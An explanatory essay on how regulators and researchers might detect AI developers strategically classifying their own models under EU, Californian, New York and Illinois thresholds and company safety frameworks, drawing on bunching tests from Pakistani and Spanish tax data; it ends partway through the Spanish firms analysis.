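# Detecting strategic self-classification by AI developers from their compliance declarations

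## What AI developers classify for themselves

Much of AI regulation relies on thresholds. A developer whose model or system crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, such as more testing, tighter security or a later release. Under many of these rules, the developer decides whether its own product crosses the threshold. This is called self-classification, and a declaration is the developer's statement of the result to the public or an authority. Taxpayers, carmakers and drug companies also report on themselves, and some have chosen an answer for its consequences rather than because the evidence best supported it. When an AI developer does this, it is called strategic self-classification. Can a regulator or researcher distinguish it from honest judgement by comparing declarations with one another?

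OpenAI made a prominent declaration when it released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Critical is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which qualifies a model as Critical. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, with no human involved. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal. OpenAI wrote both conditions, chose the benchmarks and expert exercises that would count as evidence, and judged the result. On 7 August,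 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it believed that Astra had reached that level.

Because OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the model needed safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both stages while it strengthened them. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A firm that gives itself the most burdensome rating on its own scale is not an obvious suspect for strategic self-classification. But if OpenAI had concluded in August that Astra fell just short of Critical, outsiders would have received much the same sort of document with a different rating, and no authority would have had to confirm that rating either.

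Capability levels like this one are the least precisely defined of the thresholds that developers apply to themselves. Others depend on a quantity, such as computing power or revenue, or on a system's intended use.

### Compute and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act has a stricter class for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

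The provider does its own counting to determine whether a model meets the condition. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. The provider may add arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission rejects these arguments if the provider has not substantiated them well enough, and it can also designate a model that it was not notified about. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

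The Commission makes the final decision, but the procedure usually starts from a calculation that only the provider can do exactly. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the notifications or the arguments against classification. A model missing from the list may therefore be a small model, a large one whose provider argued successfully against classification, or one that went unreported. Getting the classification wrong can lead to a fine. In August 2026, The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models had taken effect, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

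Three American states have set a higher threshold. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York's governor first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also single out the "large frontier developer", a firm that has trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

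California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law, and a developer can truthfully declare both.

In California, where the law has applied since January 2026, a developer does not register its status with anyone. It works out whether it is covered and then acts accordingly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, sets out what follows:

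- Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the report.
- A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

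The transparency report does not have to include training compute, so an outsider who sees that a company published one cannot tell whether the model was just above the threshold or at twice the threshold. Even publication is weak evidence of a developer's status, because the requirement can be met with a system card (the technical and safety document that many developers release with a model anyway). A developer that classifies itself as below the threshold publishes nothing under the Act.

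A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For the smallest firm in that class, this is under 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold determines both how much a company must disclose and whether it can be penalized under that clause. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore distinguishes honest error from gaming, but only for statements. On its face, the exception does not excuse a firm that wrongly thought it was below the threshold and published nothing.

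New York and Illinois add something close to a register of large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office must publish a list of the developers who filed. A missing or false statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates nearly the same duty from the same date, but requires renewal every year rather than every two years. Both statutes require the statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither lists compute among the required contents, although each state's agency may require further information.

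The larger penalties in both states reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says that in New York these larger penalties cover failure to file a required document, and that the new office can write further reporting rules. The rest of the New York law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois gives large frontier developers until 1 January 2028 to adopt and publish their frameworks.

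From that date Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists annual outside audits among the provisions of an earlier, vetoed California bill that its successor left out. The Illinois auditor gets access to unredacted material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and must describe any material deviation from the law's framework and transparency duties. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. This should make declarations more reliable, but only those of firms that already classify themselves as large frontier developers, because firms that have classified themselves out of the law will not hire an auditor.

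California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. Federal action could still change all of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

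### Categories of use

The AI Act classifies systems as well as models, but for systems it uses no numerical threshold. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. A system for one of these uses is high-risk by default, and its provider must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment.

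Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, as worded before the Act's amendment in July 2026, a listed system is high-risk by default but is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system qualifies for the exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that converts job applications to a common file format would probably pass as a narrow procedural task, while one that scores the applicants would not. Many products will fall between those two, and "preparatory" can be interpreted broadly.

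The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and register in a mostly public EU database. The assessment stays in the provider's files unless a national authority asks for it, so outsiders can learn that a company claimed the exemption but will find it harder to learn how good the claim was. Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, a provider faces fines if it misclassified a system as not high-risk to circumvent the requirements.

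None of this has produced a record worth comparing yet, because the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a provider doesn't avoid any high-risk duties by wrongly claiming the exemption, so the absence of suspicious claims in December 2026 is not evidence of honesty.

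### Capability levels

The third kind of threshold was voluntary at first. It comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each trigger point is a capability level. METR, an AI evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

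The frameworks with thresholds share a basic design. The developer starts from a threat, most often biological weapons, cyberattack or the automation of AI research, and describes the capabilities a model would need to make that threat materially worse. This description defines a level. The developer then tests its models, usually at set points before and after release, and compares the results with the description. If a model has reached the level, the developer must protect its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) against theft and restrict what users can do with the model. Most frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Seven of the twelve address elicitation, the effort made in testing to bring out the most a model can do. If that effort is weak, a test can place a model below a level it has reached.

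Developers use the word "critical" differently. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for its upper level, while Google DeepMind calls its thresholds in general "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft has four levels, of which critical is the highest. In the versions that METR compared, Microsoft rated a model critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI set a higher bar for Critical, requiring that a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat or carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. The baselines also differed. OpenAI measured assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured it against a world without generative AI. Comparing the firms' labels without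 their definitions will therefore show disagreements that do not exist.

These private scales now carry legal consequences. In California a large frontier developer must publish a framework, describe its thresholds, and comply with it. Violations carry the same penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois impose the same requirements, with their higher maximum penalty. The passage METR quotes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In each case the developer still writes the standard. A vague or lenient framework is easier to comply with, and writing a strict one does not reduce the penalty for breaking it. The main restraint in the state laws is publicity, since a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a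 justification within 30 days.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology moves too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a fair argument against writing capability tests into statute. But relying on transparency also means that much of the law's content depends on the quality of firms' disclosures.

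Outsiders can learn a lot about released models. The system card gives the level and usually describes the tests, and Illinois will require the risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redaction. Declarations can also change after publication. The Astra system card from OpenAI (2026) logs later changes, with entries for 22 and 29 September, so a researcher who wants to compare declarations over time needs dated copies.

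Risk summaries for models that a company uses only internally go to the state agency in confidence, and all three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

### Which declarations can be compared

The table shows how little of this reaches the public in a form that allows comparison.

| Declaration | Where it goes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU: model exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | The Commission's list of systemic-risk models, not the notice |
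| EU: model exceeds 10^25 FLOP but poses no systemic risk | Arguments sent with the notice | Nothing directly |
| EU: listed use, but not high-risk | Provider's own file and an EU database | The database entry, once the rules apply; not the file |
| California: large frontier developer | No filing of status | Framework and transparency reports, without compute |
| New York and Illinois: large frontier developer | Disclosure statement, from January 2027 | A list of those who filed |
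| Capability level of a released model | System card or transparency report | The level and a summary of the tests, with redactions |
| Risk from internal use, in the three states | Confidential summary to a state agency | Nothing |

Researchers will mostly have to work with capability levels and, from 2027, with lists of names. Regulators can see more, but each only within its own jurisdiction.

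A test for strategic self-classification would examine how declarations are distributed around a threshold, or how they differ between firms, dates or jurisdictions for comparable models. Economists and auditors have used patterns of this kind to find misreporting in tax, vehicle emissions and clinical trials. No published study appears to have run such a test on AI developers, so the case for using one is for now based on those other fields.

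The most direct comparison is between firms. If one developer regularly declares a lower level than others with models of similar ability, the difference needs explaining, provided the levels mean the same thing at each firm. Researchers can also compare a single firm's declarations from model to model. OpenAI, for example, first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and reached Critical with Astra seven months later. A researcher would check whether such steps match the test results, and whether the definition of a level changed shortly before a model would have met it.

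Comparison between jurisdictions means checking what a developer told different authorities about itself or one of its models. Europe and the American states use different thresholds, so a mismatch between them may be proper. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observes that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, which makes a mismatch between states easier to interpret. If a developer appears on New York's list in 2027 but not on Illinois's, either it does no covered business in Illinois or one of the lists is wrong.

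## Honest and strategic reasons why declarations differ

Suppose a developer tests a new model and declares that it falls just below the line that would bring extra duties. There are four possible explanations:

- The model really is below the line.
- The firm changed the product so that it would stay below the line.
- The rule is ambiguous, and the firm in good faith reads it in a way that puts the model below the line.
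- The firm shaded its measurement, or its reading of the rule, because it wanted the cheaper answer.

Of the four explanations, only shading is strategic self-classification, or gaming in the strict sense. But all four lead to the same declaration, so a test that cannot tell them apart will mark honest declarations as suspicious.

### Redesigning a product to stay below the line

People disagree about whether redesign is also a kind of gaming. Often it is what legislators wanted. A firm that removes applicant profiling from a recruitment tool avoids some duties and also spares applicants the profiling. But a firm can also redesign a product so that it falls into a category with fewer duties while remaining as dangerous as before.

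Legal scholars call this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act. They count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. A firm might try to place its product outside the law's scope, inside one of its exemptions, or in a category with lighter duties. In one precedent they cite, the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers then used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

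Firms have an obvious motive to avoid the AI Act's requirements, since estimates cited by Yew and colleagues put the cost of bringing some AI systems into compliance at up to €400,000. It is much harder to show that a redesign runs against the law's intent, because legislators wanted the Act both to protect people and to promote innovation, and a firm can usually claim that its redesign serves at least one of those aims. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts had yet to interpret the Act, that loopholes may be an inherent feature of written law, and that some lead to useful innovation. They also found little documented avoision under the Act, so their categories are mostly hypotheses supported by analogies.

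A more useful question may be whether a redesign reduced the danger or only the quantity that the rule measures. Training compute, for example, is a stand-in for risk. A firm that trains a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold uses less compute, but the risk remains if the model is as capable as larger ones. The firm's declaration is true either way, so an investigator looking for false declarations should clear the firm. A legislator who dislikes that result should change the threshold.

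Yew and colleagues' list of avoision includes conduct that changes the evidence but not the product, such as choosing tests selectively or deliberately underperforming on them. Even where this conduct is lawful, it belongs with shading, because the declaration no longer reflects what the firm would have found by testing properly.

Regulators can also limit which redesigns take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid that class merely by stating that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them. According to the law firm Freshfields, splitting a system into parts would not work either, because authorities would assess the combined system and leave out only genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work. Even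 the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a firm that ignores them will find it harder to claim later that it misunderstood the rule.

### A simple model of a declaration

A small model shows why honest and strategic declarations are so hard to tell apart. Let T be the threshold and x the true value of whatever the threshold measures. A firm declares "above" when

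x + b + e − m ≥ T

Here b is the effect of the firm's honest reading of the rule, which can raise or lower the figure, and e is measurement error. The strategic shift, m, is how much the firm lowers the figure to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold.

People easily believe what suits them, so a firm may sincerely hold a reading that it would never have reached if the other answer had been cheaper. The cleanest way to separate b from m is therefore to define b as the reading the firm would adopt if nothing depended on the result. A convenient belief then counts towards m, even though a court might treat it as good faith. A redesign affects neither b nor m, because it changes x itself.

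Now take two firms, A and B, whose models are equally capable. Each model would solve 52% of a set of difficult tasks if someone tested it thoroughly, and a capability level starts at 50%. Firm A has no unusual reading, error or strategic shift, so it publishes a score of 52 and declares "above". Firm B publishes a score of 48 and declares "below". Several accounts of firm B fit equally well:

| What happened at firm B | x | b | e | m | Published score |
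|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It honestly uses a stricter definition of a solved task | 52 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| It had an unlucky test run | 52 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 48 |
| It shaded the result | 52 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 48 |
| A mixture | 52 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 48 |

Even someone who knows that x is 52 can conclude from B's "below" only that m − b − e is greater than 2. Collecting declarations from more firms does not solve this by itself, because the honest reading and the strategic shift always enter the formula together, as b − m. Honest readings could therefore produce any pattern of declarations that strategic shifts could. Outsiders usually don't know x either, so they also can't rule out that B's model is worse than A's.

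### What would separate honest readings from shading

Progress requires information that removes some of the unknowns. The published score is r = x + b + e − m.

Suppose the duties above the threshold become more expensive on a known date, and firm B releases equally capable models before and after it. If B still reads the rule in the same way, subtracting the earlier score from the later one removes x and b, leaving the change in measurement error minus the change in m. For one firm, a drop from 52 to 48 could still be due to measurement error, but errors should largely average out over many firms.

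Governments rarely change incentives alone. If the Commission adopts its final guidelines shortly before the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, developers' honest readings of the rules will shift at about the same time as their incentives, and either could change what they declare.

If an independent tester finds that B's model solves 52% of the tasks, x is no longer in doubt. But the gap of four points still equals b + e − m, plus any error by the tester, so it could be due only to a stricter definition of a solved task. To isolate m, the tester has to apply B's own scoring rules, because b then appears in both scores and cancels out. The tester can only do this if B has published those rules in enough detail. A firm with vague rules can attribute almost any gap to differences in interpretation.

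**Repeated declarations by one firm.** If errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, five published scores in a row will all fall below the outside measurements only 1 time in 32, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A consistently strict reading could also produce this pattern, but it should lower every score, including those of models nowhere near the threshold. A firm gains from shading a score only when doing so keeps the model below the threshold. A strict reading (b) is therefore the likelier explanation if B's scores are four points low on every model, and shading (m) is likelier if they are low only on models that would otherwise have crossed the threshold.

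For AI capability tests, this calculation overstates the evidence of strategy. Weak elicitation lowers scores and few testing mistakes raise them, so honest errors tend to favor the firm. A careless tester could produce five low scores in a row without any strategic intent.

**Two declarations about one product.** When a firm describes the same model to two audiences, x is the same in both declarations. If both audiences use the same definition and the firm relies on the same test results, b and e are also the same, so any difference between the declarations comes from m. This comparison requires no outside measurement, but it cannot detect a firm that shades both declarations by the same amount.

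A provider's declarations to a regulator can also conflict with what it tells customers. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its instructions, contracts, terms of service and sales materials. A provider that tells customers its product ranks job applicants, but tells an authority that the product only prepares files, has made two declarations that cannot both be right.

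### How often honest readers disagree

All of these comparisons work better when b is small, because a difference between two firms means little if honest firms often read the same rule differently. The available evidence comes from the AI Act's risk classes for AI systems. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), providers have a lot of room for judgement when they classify their own systems, since they will have to assess and quantify the risks themselves.

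The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems for *AI Act* (2023). The systems came from company functions such as purchasing, customer service and human resources. The Act was still under negotiation, so the team worked from drafts. The team rated 19 systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited. It could not decide about the other 42 (40%). The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere between 18% and 58%.

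The unclear cases were unevenly spread. The team could not classify seven of ten systems in accounting and finance, but only one of 14 in marketing and sales. Many of the problems arose because the Act's wording does not fit the way companies work. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair might be a "safety component", but it often isn't part of the machine. It is also unclear whether a bank that looks for money laundering, as the law requires, is acting on behalf of a public authority. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class, while the European institutions involved in drafting the Act tended to put most of the unclear cases in the lower-risk class.

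The 40% figure is based on a draft that is no longer relevant, and it was probably too high even as an estimate of honest disagreement. appliedAI published the study partly to persuade negotiators to write more precise rules, and its team worked from short public descriptions, whereas a provider would know much more about its own system. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combined these 106 systems with 535 that a University of Kaiserslautern team had classified, also in 2023 and under a draft. About one in ten of the combined 641 were unclear, which implies that the Kaiserslautern team left well under a tenth of its systems undecided. Because the teams classified different systems, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the people classifying them.

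*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, is the closest thing to a replication under the adopted Act. The institute collected descriptions of the products of 628 German AI startups, had five language models vote on the risk class of each product, and had two people check the results. It could not classify 69 of the startups (11%). Of the remaining 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. The reviewers ignored the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because no official guidance on it existed yet. This left out one of the parts of the rule where honest readers are most likely to disagree.

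These studies show how often a team found a case unclear, not how often two people would give different answers. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, tested disagreement between people directly. They asked 16 AI experts, seven with a legal background, to sort eight example systems into the risk classes of the draft Act. Each expert classified four systems unaided and four with a decision tree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and anything above 0.8 is satisfactory.

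Agreement among the legal experts working unaided was only 0.51 on cases taken from the Act itself and 0.20 on harder ones. With the decision tree, it fell to 0.43 and 0.12. One of the harder cases was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and belonged in the prohibited class, while others considered it a high-risk but permissible workplace tool. The exact numbers mean little with seven lawyers and eight cases. Still, no participant had anything to gain from their answers, so the disagreement is about as close to pure b (plus some error) as a study is likely to get.

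Classification is still difficult under the final text of the Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems under the Act with a web-based tool. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment of the system. In a smaller group that the researchers watched, several people misclassified a system because they thought about how someone might misuse it instead of what it was for.

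As a rough model, suppose honest firms agree on every clear case and choose at random on every unclear one. Two honest firms with identical products will then give different answers 5.5% of the time if 11% of systems are unclear, and 20% of the time if 40% are. A test that flagged every mismatch as suspicious would produce false alarms at those rates even if nobody cheated. The rates could well be higher for capability levels, because each developer writes its own definitions.

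### Declaring too much

Firms can also declare "above" when the evidence points to "below". In the model, a firm that does this for strategic reasons has a negative m.

One reason declarations differ is caution. Suppose compliance costs €400,000 and a firm expects a fine of €10 million if an authority rejects its claim to be below the line. Declaring "above" is then cheaper if the firm puts the chance of a fine at more than 4%. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to behave this way. But caution does not always come from incentives. In the startup study, the language models rated as high-risk 49 of the 270 startups that the human reviewers considered low-risk, even though tied votes went to the lower class. The models were not subject to fines, so some over-declaration may come from honest judgments that favour the safer answer.

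Another reason is publicity. Yew and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to oversell their models' benchmark results, and that companies sometimes market products as AI when they run on human labour or simple rules. A high capability rating can also serve as publicity, because a developer that declares its model dangerously good at hacking also tells customers and investors that the model is very good. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra came with delays and restricted access, which makes publicity a less likely motive, but the rating alone cannot rule it out.

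Over-declaration can hide gaming, because upward shifts by some firms cancel out downward shifts by others in an industry average. It can also direct suspicion at the wrong firm. In a variation on the example of firms A and B, both models would solve only 48% of the tasks. Firm B reports this honestly and declares "below". Firm A wants the attention, so it adds four points and declares "above". The published scores are 52 and 48, the same as when B understated its score.

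## Bunching below a threshold in tax and trial data

When thousands of firms report a figure to the same authority, a researcher can study the whole distribution instead of comparing firms in pairs. If crossing a threshold leaves firms worse off and they have some control over what they report, more firms than expected will report values just below it and fewer will report values just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and have measured it in tax records since about 2010, so there is now a good record of what a bunching test can detect and where it goes wrong.

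### How the test works

The test works best at a notch, a threshold at which a cost or duty jumps all at once. The researcher compares the reported values with the counterfactual distribution, which is how the values would be distributed if the threshold did not exist. Nobody can observe that distribution, so the researcher estimates it from firms whose values lie too far from the threshold for it to matter to them. There are four steps:

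1. Sort the reported values into narrow bins and count the firms in each bin.
2. Leave out a window of bins around the threshold, wide enough to include every firm that may have moved.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extend it across the window.
4. Subtract the curve from the actual counts. The surplus of firms below the threshold is the excess, and the shortage above it is the gap.

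Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, a study of Spanish firms, fitted the curve with an equation of this form:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁yⱼ + β₂yⱼ² + … + β₅yⱼ⁵ + wⱼ + error

Here yⱼ is the midpoint of bin j, and wⱼ is a separate correction for each bin inside the window. The corrections keep the bins near the threshold from affecting the curve. The polynomial without the corrections is the estimated counterfactual distribution.

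Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in every bin near the threshold, and the actual counts are as follows:

| Bin | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second below the threshold | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| First below | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| First above | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Second above | 100 | 65 | −35 |
| Third above | 100 | 85 | −15 |

The excess and the gap are both 90 firms. They should match if every firm missing from above the threshold has moved below it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used this to set the upper edge of the window, moving it outwards in small steps until the excess and the gap were within about 10% of each other.

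The excess also gives an estimate of how far firms moved. In the example, dividing the 90 extra firms by 100 firms per bin gives 0.9 bins. If each bin covers €100,000 of revenue, the average response is €90,000. That average includes firms that had a reason to move but didn't.

Economists can estimate how many firms stayed above the threshold. Suppose any firm in the first bin above it would clearly gain by reporting slightly less. Sixty of the 100 expected firms are still in that bin, so 40% reacted. Dividing 0.9 by 0.4 gives 2.25 bins, or €225,000, as the typical response of a firm that reacts. This is a lower estimate, because firms further above the threshold gain less by moving and are probably less inclined to react. For an upper estimate, economists use the distance from the threshold to the point where the counts return to normal, which here is three bins, or €300,000.

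All of this requires a lot of data. If a bin is expected to hold 100 firms, chance typically moves the count by about ten, so a count of 160 is very unlikely to be luck. If a bin is expected to hold four, the same proportional surplus means six or seven firms, which happens by luck quite often. AI developers make too few declarations to fill bins of either size.

### Income tax in Pakistan

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed the method of adjusting for people who fail to react to a threshold. They used every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan for the tax years 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Unusually, Pakistan's higher tax rates applied to a person's whole income, not only to the part above the threshold. For example, when a self-employed person's income passed 300,000 rupees, the rate on all of it rose by 2.5 percentage points, adding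 at least 7,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees would have kept more after tax by earning 300,000.

Self-employed people bunched below every threshold Kleven and Waseem examined. The spikes were larger where the tax rose more, as one would expect if the tax caused them. For example, the spike at 300,000 rupees was larger than the one at 200,000, where the rate rose by only one percentage point. Wage earners, who have less control over their taxable income, bunched less. Their excess was between 50% and 80% of the height of the counterfactual distribution, compared with 90% in the worked example.

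About 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed with incomes just above a threshold stayed there, even though earning less would have left them better off. Kleven and Waseem calculated that without the frictions that kept people there, bunching would have been ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed. Experienced taxpayers made the mistake less often, which suggests that many of the others did not understand the rules. A small or absent spike is therefore poor evidence that nobody wanted to be below the threshold.

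The Pakistani data also contained innocent rounding that can look like gaming. Almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands, probably because they kept poor records. Legal thresholds tend to be round numbers too, so this habit produces a spike at the threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid crossing it. To account for this, Kleven and Waseem first removed everyone who reported a round number. They then put those people back and compared the spikes at tax thresholds with the spikes at equally round incomes, such as 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate did not change. Both checks still showed bunching at the tax thresholds.

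One of the thresholds determined a taxpayer's category rather than a rate. Pakistan taxed people as wage earners if self-employment supplied less than half of their income, and as self-employed, at much higher rates, if it supplied half or more. Fewer people than expected reported a share just above 50%, and more than expected reported one just below. But a large group reported exactly 50%, which put them in the higher-taxed category. Kleven and Waseem offered two explanations, though it is impossible to tell from the tax returns which is correct. These taxpayers may not have known the true split and entered the same amount for both kinds of income, or they may have tried to game the rule and misread how it treated a share of exactly 50%.

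Employers reported wages to the tax authority separately, so an employee could not easily understate them. Deductions and income from other sources were easier to manipulate. Among wage earners, Kleven and Waseem found about two-thirds as much bunching in wages as in total taxable income. They concluded that roughly two-thirds of this group's response was real, meaning that people actually earned less, although they could not rule out that some employers and employees had colluded.

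### Spanish firms that avoided closer scrutiny

The Pakistani taxpayers were avoiding a higher tax, whereas an AI developer that stays below a threshold mainly avoids disclosure, testing and outside scrutiny. The closest tax equivalent comes from Spain, where since 1995 a special unit of the tax authority has monitored firms with annual revenue above €6 million. These firms pay tax at the same rates and submit the same paperwork as slightly smaller ones, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and its auditors are better qualified.

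Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million, using financial statements from 1995 to 2007. The firms bunched below €6 million in every year. On average, they reported €94,000 less revenue, about 1.6% of the total. Firms that did react reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less. The €94,000 and €276,000 figures imply that about two-thirds of the firms just above the line did nothing, so frictions affect firms as well as individuals who struggle with a tax form.

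Firms seem to have cared more about the auditors than about the tax rate. During the same period, small Spanish companies paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower than others, and the revenue limit for the lower rate changed several times. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at any of those limits. They found a modest spike at about €4.75 million, where firms could become subject to an external audit of their accounts, although that requirement also depended on other measures of size.

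The response was strongest where closer monitoring would have revealed the most. When a manufacturer sells to other businesses, those customers record the purchases to claim tax credits, which gives auditors a way to check its sales. A restaurant's customers rarely keep the receipt. Firms in sectors such as metal manufacturing and transportation, which made less than 10% of their sales to consumers, reduced their reported revenue by an average of €110,000 to €150,000, compared with only €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. Restaurants may have had less to fear from the special unit because even good auditors would have struggled to catch them, so their smaller response doesn't mean they were more honest.

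None of this shows whether firms hid revenue or actually sold less. To find out, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what the same firms reported about their spending on materials and wages. They worked out what should happen to each ratio at the €6 million line under different explanations:

| Explanation | Materials as a share of revenue, moving up across the line | Wages as a share of revenue, moving up across the line |
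|---|---|---|
| Firms really produced less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hid revenue only | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hid revenue, overstated materials and understated wages | Falls | Rises |
| What the data showed | Fell from almost 80% to 78% | Rose from 10% to 11% |

In the first row, firms that hold back production to stay below the line are more productive than the other firms just below it. They use less material and labour for each euro of sales, so they lower both ratios there. A firm that hides revenue raises them, because it still reports the costs of the sales it concealed. In the third explanation, firms may also misstate their costs. Overstating materials reduces corporate tax and value-added tax, while understating wages reduces payroll tax, which was 38% of wages in Spain at the time.

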